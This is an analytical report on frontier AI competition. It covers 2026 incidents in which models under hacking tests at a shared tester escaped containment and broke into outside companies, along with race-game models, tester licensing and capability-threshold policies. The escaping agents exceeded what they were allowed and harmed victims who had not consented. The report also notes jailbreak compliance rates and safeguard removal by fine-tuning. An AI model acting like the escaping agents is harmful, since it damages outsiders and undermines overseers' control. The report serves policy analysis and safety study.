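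A shared tester can also attract thieves, because it may have access to several companies' unreleased models. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. It considers both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security.

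### Whether haste caused the accidents

Nobody has shown that time pressure caused any of these accidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions time pressure in its account. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulated attacks, but does not blame the accidents on the short schedule.

Haste may still have contributed. A team with two or three days to deliver results has little time to check each machine's connections, and testers at other firms have complained of getting less and less time to test. OpenAI restarted its tests within about three days of opening the July investigation, before its leaders had connected the problem with the warnings from May. But a longer test would not necessarily have exposed Irregular's open connection, which had existed since at least April, because somebody had to check for it specifically.

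The accidents were also too rare for spot checks to find reliably. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of finding one of the six. But if every run carried that risk independently, 10,000 runs would have a 35 per cent chance of producing at least one break-in. A tester working at this scale therefore needs software that watches every run, and Irregular says existing software does this poorly. A hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong.

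### How the risks add up

One careless developer can raise the risk for everyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 3 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. If one developer rushes and its own risk rises to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one accident rises to 1 − 0.97⁴ × 0.9, or about 20 per cent.

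The four careful developers can do little about this on their own. If one of them halved its risk to 1.5 per cent, the total would fall only from 20.3 to 19.1 per cent. If it eliminated its risk, the total would still be almost 18 per cent. Persuading the rushed developer to return to 3 per cent would reduce the danger by more than either. The extra risk from the rushed developer also grows over time. If nothing changed for five years, the chance of at least one accident would be 53 per cent with five careful developers and 68 per cent with four careful and one rushed.

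Sharing a tester changes how accidents are distributed. In every row below, each developer's risk of an accident is 3 per cent or very slightly less, but the rows differ in how much of that risk comes from a tester that all five developers use. When that tester has a fault, all five have an accident.

| Source of the risk | At least one developer has an accident | Three or more do | All five do |
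|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer has a separate 3% risk | 14% | 0.03% | 1 in 41 million |
| The tester has a 1% risk, and each developer has a separate 2% risk | 10.5% | 1% | 1% |
| The tester has a 3% risk, and there is no other risk | 3% | 3% | 3% |

All three arrangements produce about the same average number of accidents, 0.15 a year. With a shared tester, most years have fewer accidents, but the accidents happen together. This can be worse than the same number of separate accidents, because customers cannot switch to an unaffected rival and the few specialists who can investigate must deal with every case at once. The fault at Irregular affected four of the largest developers at once, although the harm was small enough for them to manage.

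A tester can also fail by missing a danger. If it uses the same inadequate test on every model, several developers may release models with the same dangerous ability, each reassured by a good result. A second tester helps only if it uses different methods, since two firms with the same test questions and software are likely to miss the same things.

A shared tester can also spread a repair quickly. Anthropic reported the fault on a Monday, and Irregular had warned OpenAI by Wednesday. Four developers with separate testers might have taken much longer to find four separate faults.

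### Lost trust and sudden rules

The nuclear industry shows how one company's accident can affect all the others. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US regulator stopped licensing new reactors for most of a year and required changes at plants across the country. The utilities then created an institute to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the companies as "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book about the institute.

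AI companies have faced milder consequences so far. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures by demanding that the companies pause development. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* attributes Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown to the series of breaches. But ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected limits on AI that September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into the whole industry, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

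In October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such accidents. Even a company that has had no accidents might want to follow them, at some cost, but they are much milder than the sudden regulation the nuclear industry faced. An accident that killed people could lead to a much stricter response.

A company that fears a public reaction also has a reason to keep quiet. Google made sure the three companies its models had entered knew, but decided against a public announcement because the models had done no damage and had stopped by themselves. The public learned of the accidents only when the Wall Street Journal reported them, about four months after they happened. This kind of silence can leave a company's rivals exposed to a fault they might share.

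### Pressure on careful rivals

Some direct evidence suggests that developers speed up when a rival does. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and apparently cost much less to build. Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. He did not say whether this would shorten any tests.

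In an earlier example, Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google executive had overruled reviewers who thought the company's chatbot Bard was not ready, at a time when Google was hurrying to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The executive replied that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to other senior leaders, who approved a limited release. Competitive pressure seems to have affected a safety decision here, though the account came partly from unnamed employees.

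Some developers have planned for this pressure by including a competitor clause in their safety policies. The clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. One careless company could then lead several others to weaken the safeguards on their own models.

An accident can also make rivals more careful. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs that its models might have reached the internet. In the laboratory race described earlier, players tended to copy an opponent's risky move, but they learned of the opponent's accidents only after the race was over. Real developers see both risky moves and accidents while they are still competing, so they may hurry after a rival's successful launch and slow down after its accident.

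### What a qualified developer must be able to do

The accidents suggest that a developer needs more than skilled researchers. It must know what its models are doing during a test, pass warnings to someone with the authority to act, and confirm that it has fixed a fault before restarting. In July, OpenAI had highly skilled staff and good monitoring software but failed at all three.

The American recommendations cover much of this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asks developers to monitor for unexpected activity and to verify containment before agents resume work. "Super intelligence" is the government's term for the AI systems concerned. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises further advice, including a risk assessment before each training run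 or test and approval from the organisation's leaders. Developers should also assume that agents will often find any mistakes in the controls. Irregular's open connection would have been less dangerous if its designers had assumed this.

The practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out the organisations the agents attack. He counts roughly 30 cases that four frontier developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that about half reached an outsider. His company sells security services, and nobody has independently checked the count. Still, none of the known victims had agreed to take part in a test, and two of the three in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic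 contacted them.

### What makes a tester qualified

The EU's Code of Practice has the most specific requirements for the people who test models. A developer that signs it must use teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are studying. Suitable experience could be, for example, a relevant doctorate or recognised research, the design of a widely used test for that danger, or three years' work in a related field. An outside tester must also have proper information security and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets.

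These requirements would help exclude a firm that knew nothing about biology from testing for biological weapons. They might not have excluded Irregular, which specialises in the security of advanced AI. Its mistake was in how it ran the test environment, and checking its staff's degrees would have done little to reveal that risk. Having an inspector check the machines' connections before a test would have been more useful.

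A tester should also be free to report bad news. Anthropic's criteria for outside evaluators include independence as well as skill. For example, evaluators should not own shares in the company or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and would be paid by it, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

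The lightest way for a government to supervise testers is to keep a register. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit required by state law. The agency would have published information about them and given the public a way to report misconduct. The Assembly passed the bill, but it did not become law that year. The register would have identified auditors without proving that they were competent. The bill's effect would also have depended on other laws requiring audits, and SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, does not require them.

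SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose information that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models for this approach to work. Strict licensing would have to avoid worsening that shortage.

Hassabis has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which licenses American stockbrokers and enforces rules on them under government supervision. Frontier developers would pay for the AI body, which would test models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor, who set up the US testing centre, objects that this would give the companies influence over their own testing. He would prefer the government to publish standard tests whose results anyone could check.

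Taylor cites the US government's programme for checking encryption products, which NIST has run since 1995. Accredited private laboratories test the products, and government staff review their results. A similar programme could suit AI because an official could inspect a laboratory's equipment and withdraw its accreditation after a serious mistake. But it could also be slow. Some encryption companies have waited more than a year for approval, by which time a frontier model would probably be out of date.

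Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a more flexible system in 2019. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and each developer would have to choose and pay one of them. The regulators could invent better ways to meet the targets, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed. Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need enough expertise to recognise leniency before it led to an accident.

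### Unequal developers and open weights

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI development, asks outside experts to grade developers' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for preparing for extreme dangers from AI that people could no longer control.

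These grades depend partly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company can get a low grade. They are also poor predictors of accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grades but still had serious accidents in 2026, although companies that search their records thoroughly will find more to disclose. The gap between the leading three and the rest is more informative than small differences within either group.

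New developers with weaker safeguards add to the danger. If two developers, each with a yearly accident risk of 10 per cent, joined the five in the earlier illustration, which each have a risk of 3 per cent, the chance of at least one accident in a year would rise from 14 to 30 per cent. A newcomer may have a small safety staff and little experience with dangerous models. It also has a strong reason to hurry if it thinks it will soon be unable to catch the leaders. But newcomers can learn from the leaders' past accidents, and some may be more careful than the leaders.

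CAISI measured one such difference in September 2025. When it used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

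DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the internal numbers needed to run a copy. Users can remove safeguards by training the model a little further. In 2023, researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If someone finds a serious fault later, other companies may already have built products on copies that the developer cannot withdraw. One flawed model can therefore cause failures at many companies, as a faulty tester can.

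OpenAI expects open models to soon match the hacking abilities behind the July accident, but it sells access to closed models, so it benefits when people think open ones are dangerous. Open weights also have a safety advantage, because researchers can test them for as long as they like without the developer's permission and won't lose access if they find an embarrassing fault.

### Who would be shut out

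Strict entry rules can protect established companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI licence that cost $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.04 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $50 billion, but a fifth from one earning $100 million. Large developers might support such a rule because they cared about safety, because it kept out competitors, or both. If they also paid for the body that wrote the rules, as in Hassabis's proposal, outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

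Having fewer developers might still make the race safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe is less likely when the same resources are divided among fewer firms. But a licensing requirement can exclude careful newcomers as easily as careless ones, and it doesn't slow companies that are already licensed. All four developers in the Irregular cases would almost certainly have qualified for a licence.

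The objection is more serious for testers, because there are so few of them. Small nonprofits may be unable to afford the paperwork. Large consulting firms can afford it, but they are more likely to have other business with the developers. A licence meant to guarantee good testers could therefore favour those who are less independent.

Evidence from financial auditing suggests that stricter oversight can improve the quality of work while reducing the number of firms. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, a 2002 US law required auditors of public companies to register with a new oversight board and accept inspections. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left this market between 2001 and 2008. Those that left tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients received stricter audits from the firms that replaced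 them. The audit market still had many firms afterwards, but similar rules might leave frontier AI with only one or two testers.

The number of testers also matters. Suppose five developers each use a different small tester, and each tester has a 2 per cent chance a year of a fault that causes an accident. There is an average of 0.1 accidents a year, and all five developers almost never have one in the same year. Strict licensing then removes four of the testers, so all five developers use the fifth, whose risk falls to 1 per cent. The average halves to 0.05, but there is now a 1 per cent chance each year that all five developers have an accident. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse five simultaneous accidents are than five separate ones.

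Governments could avoid some of this trade-off by requiring a licence only for the most dangerous tests, such as those in which a model without its usual safeguards tries to hack other computers. Small firms could then continue to write test questions or study published models without a licence. Governments could also pay for secure laboratories that any competent tester could use, so nonprofits would not have to build their own. There would need to be more than one laboratory, each with separate equipment, or a single fault could again affect every developer.

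## When rivals hold back without an agreement

Licences and inspections need an authority to impose them, but rival developers might hold back without one, and without any agreement, if each expects the other to match its pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University worked out when this is possible. Their model has two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time.

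### Two firms and a safety level

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest it can go. A firm's capability is the sum of its progress, so a year at full speed adds 1. The safety level represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and it rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, a year of safety work is enough for half a year of full-speed development.

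A disaster can't happen while both firms' capabilities are at or below the safety level. Once the more capable firm passes that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the yearly rate at which such a disaster occurs. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because capabilities above the safety level stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

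The firms care only about profit. A firm's profit rises at a rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a rate β as its rival's capability grows. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The discount rate *r* measures how much less a firm values profit that arrives a year later.

### What joint restraint is worth

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety level, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. They can both keep to the safe speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, or both race at full speed. Count each firm's current profit as 1 a year. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) with no risk of disaster, and the future is worth

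pacing = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. The hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would:

racing = 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which happens when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up each year by slowing down together. They benefit from joint restraint when it lowers the yearly hazard by more than this amount.

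For example, if *r* is 0.10, α − β is 0.05 and *g* is 0.5, the boundary is a hazard of 0.025 a year. Pacing is then worth 13.3 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times that profit at a hazard of 0.02, but only 11.1 times at 0.04.

The firms can prefer racing when the public would not. At a hazard of 0.02, they have an 18 per cent chance of causing a disaster within ten years, yet each still expects to earn more by racing. Faster profit growth makes them accept more danger. If profits grew at a rate of 0.5 a year instead of 0.05, with a discount rate high enough to keep the values finite, the firms would race unless the hazard exceeded 0.25, which is about a 22 per cent chance of disaster a year.

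### Why both might still race

At a hazard of 0.04, each firm would be 20 per cent better off if both paced, but pacing will last only if it is an equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Racing can also be an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone doesn't get the value of joint pacing.

A leader at the safety level may face a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to *g*, it avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α a year. It recovers none of that loss, whereas if both firms slowed down, each would recover part of it because its rival would also be growing more slowly. The leader will therefore slow down only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a higher boundary than the one for joint restraint.

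We need α itself to calculate this second boundary. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.05, the boundary is 0.05, and the example has three regions.

| Yearly hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 0.04 | 13.3 | 11.1 | Either one |
| 0.06 | 13.3 | 9.1 | Pacing, but not racing regardless of the rival |

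In the middle region, the firms face an assurance problem. If both are pacing and one speeds up, the other sees it and races too. The firm that sped up first gains almost no lead and ends up with a future worth 11.1 instead of 13.3. Its rival's response is believable because racing is the best reply to a firm that races. But if each firm expects the other to race from the start, neither will slow down.

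The loss from slowing down alone can be small. Fudenberg and Koh plot an example in the middle region where a firm with a narrow lead faces a rival that always races. The leader would earn only about 1.5 per cent less by keeping to the safe pace until its rival caught up than by racing immediately. It still races, although both firms would prefer joint pacing.

Unequal firms can also reach joint pacing, but the leader has to give up its lead. The firm behind races until it catches up. The leader waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further ahead. Both then settle at the safe pace. If safety work is too far behind when they start, the leader prefers to keep racing.

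The same is true of two equal firms that have already raced past the safety level. At a hazard of 0.04, the model's formulas imply that they should pause if safety work will catch up within about 3.2 years. If it will take longer, they would lose too much growth and face the danger for too long while waiting, so they race forever. With *g* at 0.5, they reach this point after racing past the safety level for about 3.2 years, so restraint is easier to establish early in a race.

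Cooperation between the firms is not always safe. If a firm's profits grow fast enough with its own capability, the two can earn more by taking turns racing above the safety level than by jointly keeping to the safe pace. Each waits while the other races because it expects its own turn. But taking turns carries a risk of disaster that joint pacing avoids.

### How faster safety work helps

Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries because it brings the safe speed closer to full speed, so the firms lose less growth by keeping to it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower boundary falls from 0.025 to 0.01 and the upper one from 0.05 to 0.02. At a hazard of 0.04, either outcome was possible before, but now each firm does better by pacing whatever its rival does, so pacing is the only equilibrium.

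With a constant hazard, sufficiently fast safety work would always end the racing equilibrium, because both boundaries approach zero as *g* approaches 1. It doesn't always do so if the hazard increases in proportion to how far the leader has gone beyond the safety level. When safety work is almost as fast as development, racing firms move beyond the safety level very slowly, so they face little danger for a long time. Faster safety work then reduces both what a firm loses by holding back and the danger that would make holding back worthwhile.

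Racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1 if the other figures are unchanged and each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the safety level adds less than about half a percentage point to the yearly hazard. Funding safety research makes restraint more likely in this version too, but the firms may still need some reason to trust each other.

### Leads that rivals cannot see

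In the analysis so far, each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. In practice, a developer may use a new model internally for months before its rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, the capability is hidden and creates neither profit nor danger.

A firm can race while its rival is still pacing, until the rival finds out. In the example, a year's delay before the rival finds out gives the firm a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but both firms are now moving at full speed, so the firm that broke away keeps its lead until a disaster occurs. The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by breaking away.

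The table applies the model's formulas to find how long the delay can be before joint pacing stops being an equilibrium.

| Yearly hazard | Longest delay that allows joint pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | Joint pacing is impossible at any delay |
| 0.026 | About 6 months |
| 0.03 | 2.9 years |
| 0.04 | 11.3 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters only when the risk is moderate. Firms don't want to hold back when the risk is low, even if they can see everything their rivals do, and they don't want to break away when it is high, even if nobody would notice.

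These delays are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times as high and *g* stayed the same, each delay would be a tenth as long, and the 2.9-year delay would become about three and a half months. In a fast-growing industry, a few months of secrecy could matter, and firms in the middle region could then gain by showing each other their unreleased work, if they had a reliable way to do so.

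More openness makes pacing possible, but the firms may still race. In this version, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every hazard and every delay, though under a less demanding definition of equilibrium than the one used for the three regions above. If two firms are level and one races, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the leading firm's capability.

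In a separate model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that cannot restart after they stop. The August version shows that even if these firms see each other perfectly, they go at least as far as a single firm with no competitor would. If firms learn of a stop very slowly, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster is certain.

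Stopping also depends on each firm's confidence that its rival will act rationally. When confidence is low, every equilibrium in the July version ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A developer that wants its rival to stop must therefore show that it has stopped and that it responds sensibly to danger.

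### The "suicide region"

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a larger shared danger makes firms more likely to hold back. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it may have no such effect. Tan considers two rival states, such as the US and China, that can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize and ends the race.

Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If it is unsafe, each rival loses *D*. The two rivals can expect

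first to deploy = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second = −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and going first is worth π*V* − *I* more than going second. A rival that expects the other to deploy will therefore try to go first whenever *V* is above *I* ÷ π, however large the catastrophe.

Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100. Going first is better than going second once *V* is above 10, but the first to deploy expects a net gain only if *V* is above 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If *V* is 20, the first to deploy expects to lose 12, but it still goes first because it would expect to lose 20 by going second.

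Doubling *D* to 200 raises the upper end of the region from 35 to 60 but leaves the lower end at 10. A worse catastrophe thus makes deployment a bad bet over a wider range without making either rival wait. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

### Why the two models disagree

Both models include a disaster that harms everyone, but they differ most importantly in what a firm can achieve by waiting. In Tan's comparison, if one rival waits, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan doesn't include the option of neither deploying, though both would then get 0 in the example, which is better than losing 12 or 20. He argues that the race is already under way and that each side must expect the other to continue.

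In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can slow down too. A leader that waits can also reduce the danger, because the hazard depends on how far the leading capability exceeds the safety level. In Tan's model, more time for safety research raises π, but he compares going first with going second at the same moment, so the comparison leaves out the safety that a delay would add. If waiting raised π from 0.8 to 0.95 in the example, the first to deploy would expect to gain 6 instead of losing 12.

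How the prize is divided also matters. The weaker firm keeps earning profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model but gets nothing in Tan's. Tan calculates that sharing the prize could remove the suicide region. In the example, the second rival would need about 42 per cent of the value of a safe AGI. His other remedy is a deposit of twice *D*, which a rival would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. He accepts that nobody could post that much against a catastrophe that might destroy humanity, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some rushed deployments.

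The two models also differ in how long the competition lasts. In Tan's model, the rivals face one irreversible deployment, after which a broken promise has no further consequences. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the firms compete again every day, so each can punish the other by racing.

A race between states can reasonably be modelled with assumptions other than Tan's. He acknowledges that a RAND model that lets rivals choose whether to start racing can produce stable restraint, if the feared harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a one-shot model of two states. In that model, a state that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, whereas a state that pauses can still win, more slowly but without that risk.

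In one of their settings, the winner takes everything and the states are equally capable. Their formulas imply that if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times the value of the prize, a state does best to pause when its rival pauses. Above 8.9 times, it does best to pause even when its rival races. Between those figures, the states face an assurance problem, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. A winner-takes-all prize is therefore not enough to force a race if a cautious state has some chance of winning and its caution reduces the danger.

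Roussel and colleagues also find that the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the pro-pause Future of Life Institute. But anyone can check the stated formulas that produce the thresholds, and the main uncertainty is whether the formulas' assumptions fit real states.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit today's commercial race better than Tan's. American developers overtake one another often, lose customers without losing everything, and see each other's released models. Tan's model would fit better if recursive self-improvement were about to give one developer a lasting advantage. He expects reliable information about rivals to calm the early part of such a race but to set off a sprint when a rival is close to deployment, so restraint that had lasted for years could fail when the danger was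 greatest.

### What the pacing model leaves out

Restraint would probably be harder to sustain among more than two developers than in Fudenberg and Koh's two-developer model. If two of three developers held back and the third raced, the third would take the lead and determine the danger for all of them. The other two would lose growth without making anyone safer.

The firms in the model care only about profit, so they count a disaster only as the loss of their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. Real companies have other reasons to slow down or keep racing. Their staff may refuse to join a reckless race, but Anthropic's large compute commitments make a long slowdown more expensive than it is in the model, where firms have no bills to pay.

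The model also requires both firms to know where the safety level is, how quickly it is rising and how dangerous it is to pass it. Nobody has measured any of these for frontier AI. The accidents of 2026 are little help in estimating the hazard, because none came close to ending a developer's profits, let alone its rivals'. We can therefore use the model to understand what makes restraint possible, but not to tell which region today's developers are in.

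### Companies that disagree about the danger

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms agree about the risk. A rough way to relax this assumption is to compare each firm's own estimate of the risk with the boundaries of 0.025 and 0.05 in the example.

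Two companies can disagree somewhat about the hazard and still both hold back. If one puts it at 0.03 and the other at 0.04, both prefer joint pacing, and each will keep to it as long as the other does. But if the second company's estimate is 0.02, it expects to earn more by racing. The first company can see that its rival will race, so its best reply is to race too, whether its own estimate is 0.03 or 0.04.

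A company that estimated the hazard at 0.06 would slow down while it was ahead, whatever its rival did. Once the less worried company caught up and kept racing, the cautious company could no longer reduce the danger by staying slow, so it would race too. The less worried company therefore determines how fast both eventually go, and showing it evidence that changed its mind would do more for safety than showing more evidence to a company that was already alarmed.

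In Tan's model, by contrast, it makes no difference if companies disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be, because each company's own estimate cancels out of its decision. A company that is more pessimistic about whether AGI will be safe, whoever builds it, rushes only for a somewhat larger prize. In the example, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the minimum prize for rushing from 10 to 16.

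The dangerous disagreement in Tan's model is about whose AGI would be safer. If a company gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 70 per cent chance, going first reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With *D* at 100, that reduction is worth 10 to the company, more than the deployment cost of 8, so it would rush to deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so among companies that think their own AGI is safer than their rivals', those that fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

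Developers do reason this way. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk's description of xAI as a corrective to its competitors. But Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is what a worried firm might choose in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The delay is too short to show which model describes the company better.

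## Common capability thresholds

Companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is today may still agree on what they would do if a model reached a particular ability. A capability threshold turns this into a rule by stating the level of ability at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place. If rivals adopted the same thresholds, each would know when the others had to hold back and what would allow them to continue.

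### How a threshold works

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the basic form of these commitments. If a model has ability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays release or development until they are ready. In the main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is whatever protection keeps ordinary customers from easily getting that help. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the essay, helped develop the idea in 2023. He later joined Anthropic, and he is married to its president.

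To apply a capability threshold, a developer needs a test of the capability and a result that counts as reaching the threshold, and it needs to act on that result. Safeguards take time to build and developers don't run a full set of tests every day, so they often set an alert below the level they consider dangerous.

Suppose a score of 70 on some test means real danger, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer tests every two months and needs three months to build the safeguards. A model could reach the alert score just after a test, so it could take up to two months to notice and three more to get the safeguards ready. The alert score therefore has to be 70 − 5 × 5, or 45. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, the alert score would have to drop to 20, and the developer would be building safeguards against a danger that still looked remote.

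### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

A few days after Google's announcement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included all five developers compared below and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The thresholds were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

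The Seoul commitments gave the companies a common procedure, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had reached them. No signatory promised to stop when another company's model crossed a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies and finds that the policies share several elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and limits on how models are released.

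Early policies were often vague, and the companies that wrote them called them exploratory. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this as the quickest way to learn, much as a software company releases a rough product and improves it. That is reasonable for a single company, but it makes coordination harder because rivals can't rely on commitments that a company expects to rewrite within a year.

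Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, and thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one policy and follow another.

### Five policies compared

Companies revise these policies often, so some details may have changed since the dates shown. OpenAI, for example, announced a rewrite of its policy in August 2026.

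| Developer and version | Risk areas | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Yes, with conditions |
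| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models; automated research | Written descriptions of abilities | Regular risk reports and a published safety plan | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Part of the rule on when to pause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyber attack, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alerts | Stronger security for weights; a written safety case before release | Internal governance bodies | Google said in 2025 that its own adoption may depend on others' |
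| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Whether a model would help to cause a listed catastrophe, or uniquely enable it | No release if it helps significantly; stop development if it uniquely enables it | Senior leaders | None explicit |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Mostly behaviour, such as answering 1 in 20 forbidden requests | Better safeguards before release | Named staff responsible for each risk | None as explicit as OpenAI's |

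Each company decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold. Meta has no explicit competitor clause, but the word "uniquely" in its threshold can have a similar effect. If a rival's model already makes a catastrophe possible, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely, so Meta could conclude that it falls below the top level.

### Why two cyber levels are not the same

Most of these policies cover cyber attacks, but OpenAI and Google define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large hacking operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its Critical level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google's level depends on how much a model helps attackers and whether that help would add severe harm.

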